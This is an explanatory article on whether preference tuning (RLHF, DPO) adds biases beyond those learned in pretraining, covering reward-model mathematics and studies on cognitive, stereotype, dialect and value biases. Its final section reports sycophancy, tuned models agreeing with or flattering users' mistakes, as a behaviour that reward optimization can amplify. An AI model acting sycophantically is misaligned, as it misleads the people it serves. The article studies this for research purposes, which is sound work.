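# Does RLHF add biases beyond those in pretraining data, and how do human raters' biases shape reward models?

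## How pretraining and preference tuning each take in human bias

A large language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each one from probabilities it learned from examples. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in several stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Later stages adjust the model. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

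Both pretraining text and raters' judgments can carry people's systematic biases. Language models show many biases that resemble human ones, such as favouring whichever option comes first in a list. These may come from the text, the judgments, or something in the training procedure itself. The source matters to anyone who wants to remove a bias, since cleaning up the text will do little about one that came from the raters.

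### Learning by imitation

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token from the text so far, and each update raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Training treats prejudiced and fair remarks alike, so the model learns how often people write each in a given context. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A base model might continue with "What is the capital ..." because it is extending a pattern of questions.

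Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model to answer requests. Developers collect requests with good answers attached and continue the same next-token training, usually counting only the tokens of the answer. The model is still learning by imitation, but from a different set of authors. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, Lambert estimates that developers used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly by human writers. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's developers refreshed their chat data with answers from recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. Such chat models have normally already been through preference tuning, so a new model can pick up the habits of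 preference tuning from their answers before its developers train it on any comparisons.

### From one comparison to a changed model

Some requests have no right answer to copy or check. One of Lambert's examples is a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warm answer calls the situation stressful, suggests one quick run-through and encourages the user to rest.

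Preference tuning starts with a rater, typically a paid worker, who reads two answers and marks the better one. The rater may also indicate how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but developers generally reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. They collect ratings because judging an answer is easier than writing one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert observes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

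The developers then turn many verdicts into a score. They take a language model, usually the instruction-tuned one, and add a small output layer so that it reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. This is the reward model. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects its numbers to the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

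The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means that 73 percent of raters should prefer the leader, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, it minimizes the loss

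$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the rater chose the warm answer. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.31 if the warm answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 if the blunt answer does. If 73% of raters prefer the warm answer, the average loss is lowest when the warm answer scores almost exactly 1 point higher.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the logistic curve σ corresponds to assuming one particular form of random noise in the raters' choices. The formula therefore allows for random errors but has no separate term for systematic ones. If raters favour the warm answer, the fitted score is the same whether they do so because it helps the user more or because warmth is pleasant to read and they haven't thought much about the advice.

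Next comes the update to the language model itself, which researchers in reinforcement learning call the policy and write as $\pi$. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Without a brake, this process would chase every quirk in the scores, so developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt in this form:

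$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The optimization strength β sets how hard the tuning pushes, and a larger β means a weaker penalty and a harder push. (Lambert's textbook puts β in front of the KL term instead, so there a larger value means a gentler push.)

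If one ignores the practical limits of training, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with its score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the blunt answer 70 percent of the time and the warm one 30 percent. If the warm answer scores 1 point higher and β = 1, its probability rises to 54 percent. With β = 3, it rises to 90 percent, although only 73 percent of raters preferred it. The objective does not require the model to reproduce the split among the raters.

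Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective as RLHF but trains directly on the raters' comparisons, without a reward model, so the raters' leanings matter there too. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker rather than a rater decides whether an answer is right, for example by running the model's code. Many released models have been through instruction tuning, some form of preference tuning and RLVR, so a difference between a base model and the released version could come from any of these stages.

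### Writing and judging

The argument that RLHF is a separate source of bias starts from the observation that people behave differently when they judge text than when they write it. During pretraining, a model picks up the biases in people's writing. Preference tuning then rewards whatever appeals to people choosing between answers, including things they would rarely write themselves.

In web search, for example, people tend to click on results near the top of the page regardless of their relevance, as Wang, Cai and colleagues noted in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023). It was an early paper on whether a model trained on both human text and human preferences inherits human cognitive biases. This clicking habit hardly shows up in writing. Someone who clicks the top link and later writes about what she read leaves no sign of where the link was, but the habit would be clear from a log of her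 clicks.

Length may work in a similar way. A long answer takes effort to write, and people who answer a stranger's question online often stop after two lines. But when the same people compare two lines with a full page, they may take the page as a sign of care. Factors outside the text can also influence raters. Lambert mentions in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. In his lecture on preferences, he makes the broader point that a reward model combines the quality of the answer with the rater's psychology, culture and even the labelling interface in one number.

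Pretraining and preference tuning also draw on different people. The web has a vast number of authors. Lambert writes that professional workforces, following detailed instructions, produce the preference datasets for the most popular models.

However, the distinction between writing and judging is less clear than this argument requires. Web text also contains judgments, in product reviews and marked essays, and advertisers write with their readers' weaknesses in mind. The reward model also begins as a pretrained language model, so it can favour an answer for reasons that it learned from text and that no rater shared. Finding the same bias in raters and in a tuned model therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that the raters' bias caused the model's.

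### What counts as a bias, and what counts as adding one

The word "bias" covers several things, which can have different origins. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate) and position bias (choosing an option because of where it appears). Social biases concern groups of people, as when a model rates the same CV lower under a different name. Stylistic biases favour a manner of writing, such as length or heavy formatting, whatever the content. Lambert also lists prefix bias, where the opening of an answer counts for too much, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, which doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

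Written text is full of stereotypes, so pretraining is an obvious possible source of social bias. A tendency to use bullet points more plausibly comes from raters. Because different kinds of bias may have different sources, evidence about one kind is weak evidence about another.

Researchers can measure many of these leanings with matched prompts, which are identical except for one detail that should not matter. To test for anchoring, for example, an experimenter could ask a model for a fair price for a ten-year-old hatchback, then use a second, separate prompt that adds the car's stock number, 9,400. If the model's estimates over many runs average 5,000 dollars without the stock number and 5,600 with it, the bias score is the difference, 600 dollars. To compare questions that use different units, the experimenter can divide this score by the distance between the stock number and the first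 estimate, which is 4,400. In this example, the estimate moved about 14 percent of the way towards the stock number. A further prompt with a low stock number tests whether the model simply raises its price whenever a listing contains more detail.

When the model chooses instead of estimating, the score is a difference between probabilities. For position bias, it can be how often the model picks an option when it is listed first minus how often it picks the same option when it is listed second.

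Experimenters can estimate the effect of tuning by running the same prompts on a base model and its tuned descendant and comparing the scores. But a base model may respond to a question with more questions, so they have to rephrase the prompt as a document to complete, or read the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. This change in format can itself shift the score.

With scores in hand, the claim that RLHF "adds bias" splits into three:

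- **Enlarging a bias.** The base model already moves 5 percent of the way towards the anchor, and the tuned model moves 14 percent.
- **Introducing a bias.** The base model ignores the anchor and the tuned model does not.
- **Changing a bias until it no longer resembles the human one.** People drift towards the number, for instance, while the tuned model drifts away from it, or reacts only when the number appears in digits. To show this, researchers also need scores from people who answered the same prompts.

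In practice, it can be hard to tell whether tuning has enlarged an existing bias or introduced a new one. In the idealized solution above, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. Shapira and colleagues accordingly hold that optimization pressure can amplify a bias but does not create it, and they look for the source in the learned reward. But language models give almost every answer some small probability. If the starting model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts, and that answer outscores every alternative by 3 when β is 3, tuning raises its share to about 45 percent. An experimenter who had tested the starting model a few hundred times would probably not have seen that answer, and would report that tuning had introduced a new bias.

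### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Claims about raters' biases also depend on who the raters are, and many of them are now language models. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says AI feedback became the default after early debates about whether it worked. One reason is price. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, he estimates that a single human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback. A model chose the better of two answers based on a principle from a written list, and training then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

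Human labels remain in use, and Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat them as a competitive advantage. Technical reports on open models show developers combining human labels with model-generated data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, including two human-annotated sets of about 10,000 and 40,000. For other pairs, the developers had a stronger model write the bad answer and a weaker one write the good answer.

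Other developers train an AI judge on preference data and use it to supply the reward. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on synthetic safety data and human comparisons, some of them from Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a judge reads the conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both for helpfulness and then ranks them. During tuning, it does this for every pair of answers the model generates to a prompt. For tasks that no checker can verify, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a judge to compare each answer with a fixed reference. Its developers lower the judge's own training reward when it reaches the right verdict through flawed reasoning.

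Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the exact balance of human and AI labels used for the latest models. As a rule of thumb, he says that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning, a consistent error in one direction. Random disagreements among thousands of people partly cancel out, while a single judge model can repeat one mistake across a whole dataset. The rule probably understates human bias, because a leaning that most raters share won't cancel out. An AI judge is also a tuned language model, so a bias in its labels may come from human raters, its pretraining text, or the way its developers trained it to judge.

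## The view that biases come from pretraining and tuning only adjusts them

On this view, a language model acquires its biases while learning to predict text, and later tuning only changes how strongly they show. Some early evidence seemed to contradict this. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave base models and their tuned versions questions adapted from classic psychology experiments, and the tuned models looked far more biased.

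The experiments covered three human biases. The decoy effect is a shift towards an option when a clearly worse version of it is also available. A shopper choosing between a $130 phone and a better one at $350 becomes more likely to buy the $350 phone when the shop also stocks a third that costs more than $350 and is no better. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure things. Many people take a certain $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both probabilities are a quarter as large, 25 percent for $3,000 and 20 percent for $4,000, they tend to choose the $4,000. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. It doesn't follow from "all diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent" that some diamonds are transparent, but the flaw is easier to see when the argument is about invented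 things called zints and thades.

The bias score was how much more often a model picked a target option when the trigger was present. On the certainty effect, the base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and the next version, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF, scored 0.67. After instruction tuning, Google's T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 on one of the belief-bias tests, and Mistral 7B went from 0.01 to 0.26. The decoy results were more mixed. The tuned T5 scored −0.18 when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, because it already chose that product nearly every time and the decoy could only reduce how often it did.

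Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning either introduces these biases or amplifies them. Their evidence is stronger for instruction tuning than for RLHF. The tuned versions of T5 and Mistral had only instruction tuning. OpenAI did not publish its training details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase from 0.24 to 0.67 came from RLHF.

### What a score of zero means

A base model can score zero because it has no bias, or because it isn't really answering the question. On the decoy questions, base GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. A model that ignores the prices cannot be swayed by them. Belief bias also requires some competence, since a believable conclusion can only mislead a model that is trying to judge whether the argument is valid. Among the GPT-3 models, the more accurate ones on this task were also the more biased. (GPT-4 broke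 the pattern, with higher accuracy and less bias than the tuned GPT-3 models.)

Itzhak and colleagues tried to address this problem by first showing base models a few sample questions, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to teach them the format. Most scores stayed low, but base Mistral's score on the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 its tuned version scored without examples. At least in that case, the model could show the bias before any tuning. The researchers also had to read the base models' choices from answer probabilities and the tuned models' choices from generated text.

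The same difficulty arises with social bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two small versions of the open model OLMo 2 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The models strongly favored particular answer letters. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so a model that mostly answers "B" gets a bias score near zero. But when the researchers compared sentence probabilities directly, the same models favored stereotyped sentences.

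So a base model may have a bias that doesn't show in its answers. In 2025, three of the four researchers behind the original experiment designed a new one around this possibility.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes latent bias, a tendency the model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which shows up in its answers. If tuning mainly brings out latent biases, a base model could score zero on a bias test and still determine which biases the models tuned from it will have.

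The study started with OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B, two models whose developers had released the training data. Both models' bias scores were near zero before instruction tuning and much larger afterward, but not always in the same direction.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
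| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The middle row has the sharpest contrast. Tuned T5 accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions about real objects more often than valid arguments about invented ones, whereas tuned OLMo did the opposite. The difference could come from the pretrained models or from the instruction data, because T5's developers tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks, while OLMo's used Tulu-2, which consists mostly of conversations with an assistant.

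To find out, the researchers tuned each base model on each dataset. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, for a total of twelve models. The direction of each model's average bias was the same whichever dataset it was tuned on. OLMo's score on valid arguments averaged −0.20 after training on its own data and −0.23 after training on T5's. T5's score averaged 0.10 after training on its own data and 0.08 after training on OLMo's.

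They then did the same for 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, which puts the model in the place of a manager making a decision. In the anchoring test, a quality assurance manager decides how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure, and the anchor is the question of whether the share will be more than 74 percent. The benchmark has 1,000 such cases for each bias.

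The researchers used each model's 32 scores to measure how far apart the models were. They then calculated a silhouette score, which compares each model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score of 0 means the grouping explains nothing. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. On average, models with the same pretraining were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were about 4 percent closer.

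A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and the two groups overlap a good deal. But when Itzhak and colleagues represented each bias by its scores in 200 scenarios, an algorithm given no information about their origins grouped the models by pretraining with only two exceptions.

The result also held for six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping by pretraining gave 0.096 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.014. This is useful support because these groups had updated all of their models' parameters, while Itzhak and colleagues' main experiment had used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split would come up by chance one time in ten.

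The strength of a bias was much less stable than the overall pattern. The original tuned T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments, but the versions the researchers retrained with LoRA on a reduced copy of the same data averaged 0.10. On in-group bias, the original scored 0.90 and the three retrained copies scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. One OLMo copy scored −0.68 on negativity bias, while the other two scored −0.03 and 0.10. Even if tuning only adjusts a bias, it can evidently change it from severe to negligible, which matters to anyone using the model.

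Another limitation of the swap is that it compares one instruction dataset with another, not tuning with no tuning. If every instruction dataset made models more prone to some bias, all twelve models would have that bias, and the comparison would attribute none of it to instruction data. Belief bias on invalid arguments may be such a bias, since it rose from about zero to 0.53 in OLMo and 0.39 in T5, but the researchers left it out of the swap. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining explains why tuned models differ from each other, but weaker evidence about why they are more biased than base models.

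It also does not show that the pretraining text is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, and "pretraining" here covers all of these differences. The replication with Llama 2 and Mistral is more informative on this point than its size would suggest, because those two models are more alike in design.

For the question of raters, the most serious limitation is that the researchers swapped instruction data and used no preference data. A bias could first enter when the model learns from comparisons, as seems to happen with a preference for harmless-looking options that appears at the DPO stage. Testing for this requires copies of a model from before and after preference tuning.

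### Stereotypes from the first training step to the last

OLMo 2's developers released checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from pretraining through instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, including these. An AI judge supplied most of OLMo 2's preference labels, so testing its checkpoints can show the effects of preference tuning but little about the influence of human raters.

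Their main measure was CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. They recorded how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A model with no overall leaning would do so 50 percent of the time. The table shows the percentages for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters. Mid-training is a short final phase of pretraining on selected data.

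| Stage | All pairs | Gender | Race | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 38.4 |
| End of main pretraining | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 53.2 |
| End of mid-training | 59.7 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
| After instruction tuning | 59.1 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| After DPO | 59.9 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |
| After RLVR | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

Nearly all of the rise happened early. The model had reached 58 percent after 130,000 of its 1.9 million pretraining steps, around the time its general language ability was improving fastest. The later stages changed very little. The stereotyped sentence won in 1,002 pairs at the end of mid-training, 991 after instruction tuning, 1,005 after DPO and 1,001 after RLVR.

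The scores for individual categories changed more than the total. Between the end of mid-training and the final model, the score for race fell by almost four points, while those for gender and nationality rose by three to five. Most of the change in race and nationality came during instruction tuning, before the model was trained on any comparisons. Each shift amounts to 10 to 20 sentence pairs, so it may be partly noise.

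Yahia and colleagues also looked for the source of the stereotypes in a sample of the pretraining data. They counted how often the words in each test sentence occurred within 40 words of each other. If a group's name appeared near the stereotyped word more often than near its opposite, the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent in the untrained model, became consistent after about 2,000 steps and persisted through all the later tuning. It also remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. Of the evidence for the pretraining view, this result most directly links a particular bias to particular text.

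Changing the pretraining data also changed the scores. Among 25 models that differed only in that data, the share of stereotyped choices ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 percent. Among ten copies of another small model that differed only in random seed, it ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent. Both ranges are several times wider than the 0.8 points separating the tuning stages of OLMo 2. Leaving out Reddit had mixed results. It brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both CrowS-Pairs and a second test, StereoSet, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

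A further experiment examined where stereotypes arise inside the models, using pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The researchers scrambled the model's representation of "Italy" with random noise, which removed much of what triggered the stereotype. They then restored the model's original internal state at a single position and layer, and measured how much of its preference for "lazy" came back. They repeated this for every position and layer to map which ones contributed to the stereotype. The maps for base and tuned models were very similar in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Restoration also worked about as well when the base model's state was put into the tuned model, or the reverse. Tuning had apparently left the internal processes behind these stereotypes in place.

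### Why preference tuning might leave a stereotype alone

The idealized solution to the RLHF objective suggests an explanation. For any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, it implies that

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}+\beta\,\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]$$

The tuned model's odds of giving one answer over another are the starting model's odds, shifted by the difference in reward. Suppose the starting model gives a stereotyped answer 60 percent of the time and its opposite 40 percent. If the reward model scores the two equally, the split stays at 60 to 40 however strong the tuning is. Raters rarely see two answers that differ only in a stereotype, so the reward model may learn nothing about the difference, in which case the tuned model keeps the bias from pretraining.

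But the same formula shows that tuning doesn't always leave a bias unchanged. If the stereotyped answer scored half a point lower and β were 3, its share would fall from 60 to 25 percent. The flat scores in OLMo 2 are therefore what one would expect if its preference data contained little about these stereotypes. They don't show that preference tuning is too weak to increase or reduce a bias that the data does address.

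CrowS-Pairs may also miss some effects of tuning, because it measures the probability of a bare sentence, while tuning changes how a model answers requests. A tuned model might assign "Old people can't learn new tricks" the same probability as before and still reply with an objection when a user says it. Its answers could also be more biased than its sentence probabilities suggest, for instance if it agrees with a prejudiced user. Yahia and colleagues chose a probability test partly because early checkpoints can't answer questions properly, and the problem with answer letters affected BBQ, their one test with written answers. Their results show that the associations persist, but not how much they affect a tuned model's answers to users.

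### Covert racial bias under three tuning methods

Some racial bias doesn't depend on any mention of race. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and describe the speaker. The researchers showed Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English and versions of them in Standard American English, and asked it to complete sentences such as "A person who says … is …". They compared the probabilities the model gave to many personality traits and occupations after each dialect, and called the difference covert bias. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White".

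The researchers tuned the model with DPO, ORPO and RLOO. DPO and ORPO learn directly from comparisons, while RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. The comparisons came from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which human raters had chosen the better answers. This makes the experiment a closer test of raters' influence than the one on OLMo 2.

Base Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern remained after all three methods. DPO made the average trait about 19 percent more probable after African American English relative to Standard American English, but it shifted nearly all traits by a similar amount, so the traits most associated with each dialect stayed much the same. Overt bias changed more, and less evenly. Both kinds of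 bias changed much less when the researchers instruction-tuned the model before DPO. They got similar results when they trained for three times as long, used other preference datasets or started from Mistral 7B, whose covert biases followed a different pattern before tuning.

They also used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 of Anthropic's examples into African American English, in case the model only needed more exposure to the dialect. Tuning on these translations moved the associations somewhat further towards that dialect, but the general pattern remained.

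These results fit the explanation from the reward formula. Anthropic's raters were choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two answers, and few of their choices would have revealed anything about how a model should regard speakers of different dialects. Barnhart and colleagues wonder how anyone could collect preference data about something not stated in the text.

However, their tuning, which used LoRA and at most three passes through the data, was mild compared with what large developers do. When they tested Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had tuned much more extensively, they found a different pattern. Covert bias varied less from trait to trait, but the model now associated the great majority of traits with Standard American English. They judged that it had lost some biases and gained others. This counts against the idea that tuning only adjusts existing biases, although Meta combined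 several kinds of tuning and the comparison can't show which one was responsible.

### What reward models inherit

The base model affects the tuned model's odds through the first term of the formula, π₀. It may also affect the second term, because the reward model starts as a pretrained model too. If so, part of the effect that opponents of the pretraining view attribute to human feedback comes from pretraining.

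In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant scoring every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had made both a Gemma and a Llama reward model with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "love" highest, while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest.

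The scores also had features that are hard to trace to raters' considered preferences. The reward models overvalued tokens that are common in text. When the question asked for the greatest thing, they also distinguished more finely among positive words than negative ones, and when it asked for the worst thing, this reversed. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people. The models could well have learned to overvalue common words in pretraining, which teaches a model how frequent each word is. But raters may also like familiar words, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

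The contrast between love and freedom was easier to trace. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models differ in what they value and not only in which words they favor. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama reward models had 3.7 communion words and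 2.3 agency words.

The researchers then checked the earlier training stages and found the same split in the word probabilities of both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The pretrained versions had never been through preference tuning.

They also made use of the mathematics of RLHF. If a tuned model is a base model reweighted by a reward, then one can take any two models, treat the second as a tuned version of the first and work out the reward that would have produced it. Apart from a constant for each prompt, it is proportional to

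$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

This ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so Christian and colleagues multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. They then calculated the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. Out of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size. The procedure was not set up to look for agency or communion, so this may be one of the largest differences between the two families on this question.

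Finally, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings for both. They varied the amount of data and used two preference datasets that shared no examples, one of them a public set of about 77,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels. They report that the difference between the families appeared again and was "surprisingly durable". Because the Llama and Gemma reward models learned from the same comparisons, the raters cannot be the reason they disagree.

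Raters still matter. Christian and colleagues found that the best predictor of how similarly two reward models would rank the tokens was how close they were on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. In a regression with both factors, leaderboard position had a coefficient of 0.69 and the base model only 0.05. Models that match the benchmark's rankings also tend to match each other, whatever their base model. The regression probably understates the base model's role, because the two factors overlap in this sample. Gemma models held the top three of the ten places, and all six Llama models came just below them.

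Some of the lowest scores also seem to come from the preference data. Several reward models gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused this. Words for these groups appear disproportionately in offensive answers, which raters reject, and a reward model can learn to penalize the word along with the insult. This can happen even if the raters aren't prejudiced, and they may have been trying to prevent harm to these groups.

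## The view that raters' biases pass through the reward model and grow

On this view, preference tuning amplifies biases that come from raters. If raters often choose answers with some undesirable feature, the reward model can learn to score that feature highly, and tuning can then make it far more common than the raters' votes would suggest. Tuning can leave a bias from pretraining unchanged if that bias doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

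The best-studied example is sycophancy. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One reply might tell the user they are basically right, while another might explain that muscle can shrink but doesn't become fat. Shapira and colleagues, who use this example, worked out when raters' choices between such replies will make a tuned model more likely to endorse a user's mistake.

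### From votes to a reward gap

Their calculation uses only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, since no other comparison reveals which kind raters prefer. For each of these mixed pairs, take the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are the difference in reward that would produce that probability. The average over all mixed pairs measures the raters' tilt towards agreement:

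$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues prove that $B$ equals the reward gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. If 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

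The gap can be negative even when agreement wins most votes, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54 percent of all comparisons. But each mild answer contributes 0.41 to the average and the fawning one contributes −4.60, so the gap is about −0.09, and the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

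Raters may also have preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward gap can then differ from $B$ and even have the opposite sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where $B$ is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the two can diverge. If the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, the gap is at least

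$$B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With δ = 0.1, a 60 percent tilt is certain to survive an average error of 3 percentage points, but not one of 4.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Next comes the tuning itself. Let $g(y)$ be any feature of an answer, such as 1 if it endorses the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. For the idealized solution to the RLHF objective, Shapira and colleagues show that tuning changes the average of this feature by

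$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive if, among the starting model's own answers, those with the feature tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$. Tuning therefore makes more common whatever happens to accompany high reward, including features that nobody meant to reward. For a feature that is either present or absent, the change becomes

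$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $p$ is the starting share of agreeing answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers.

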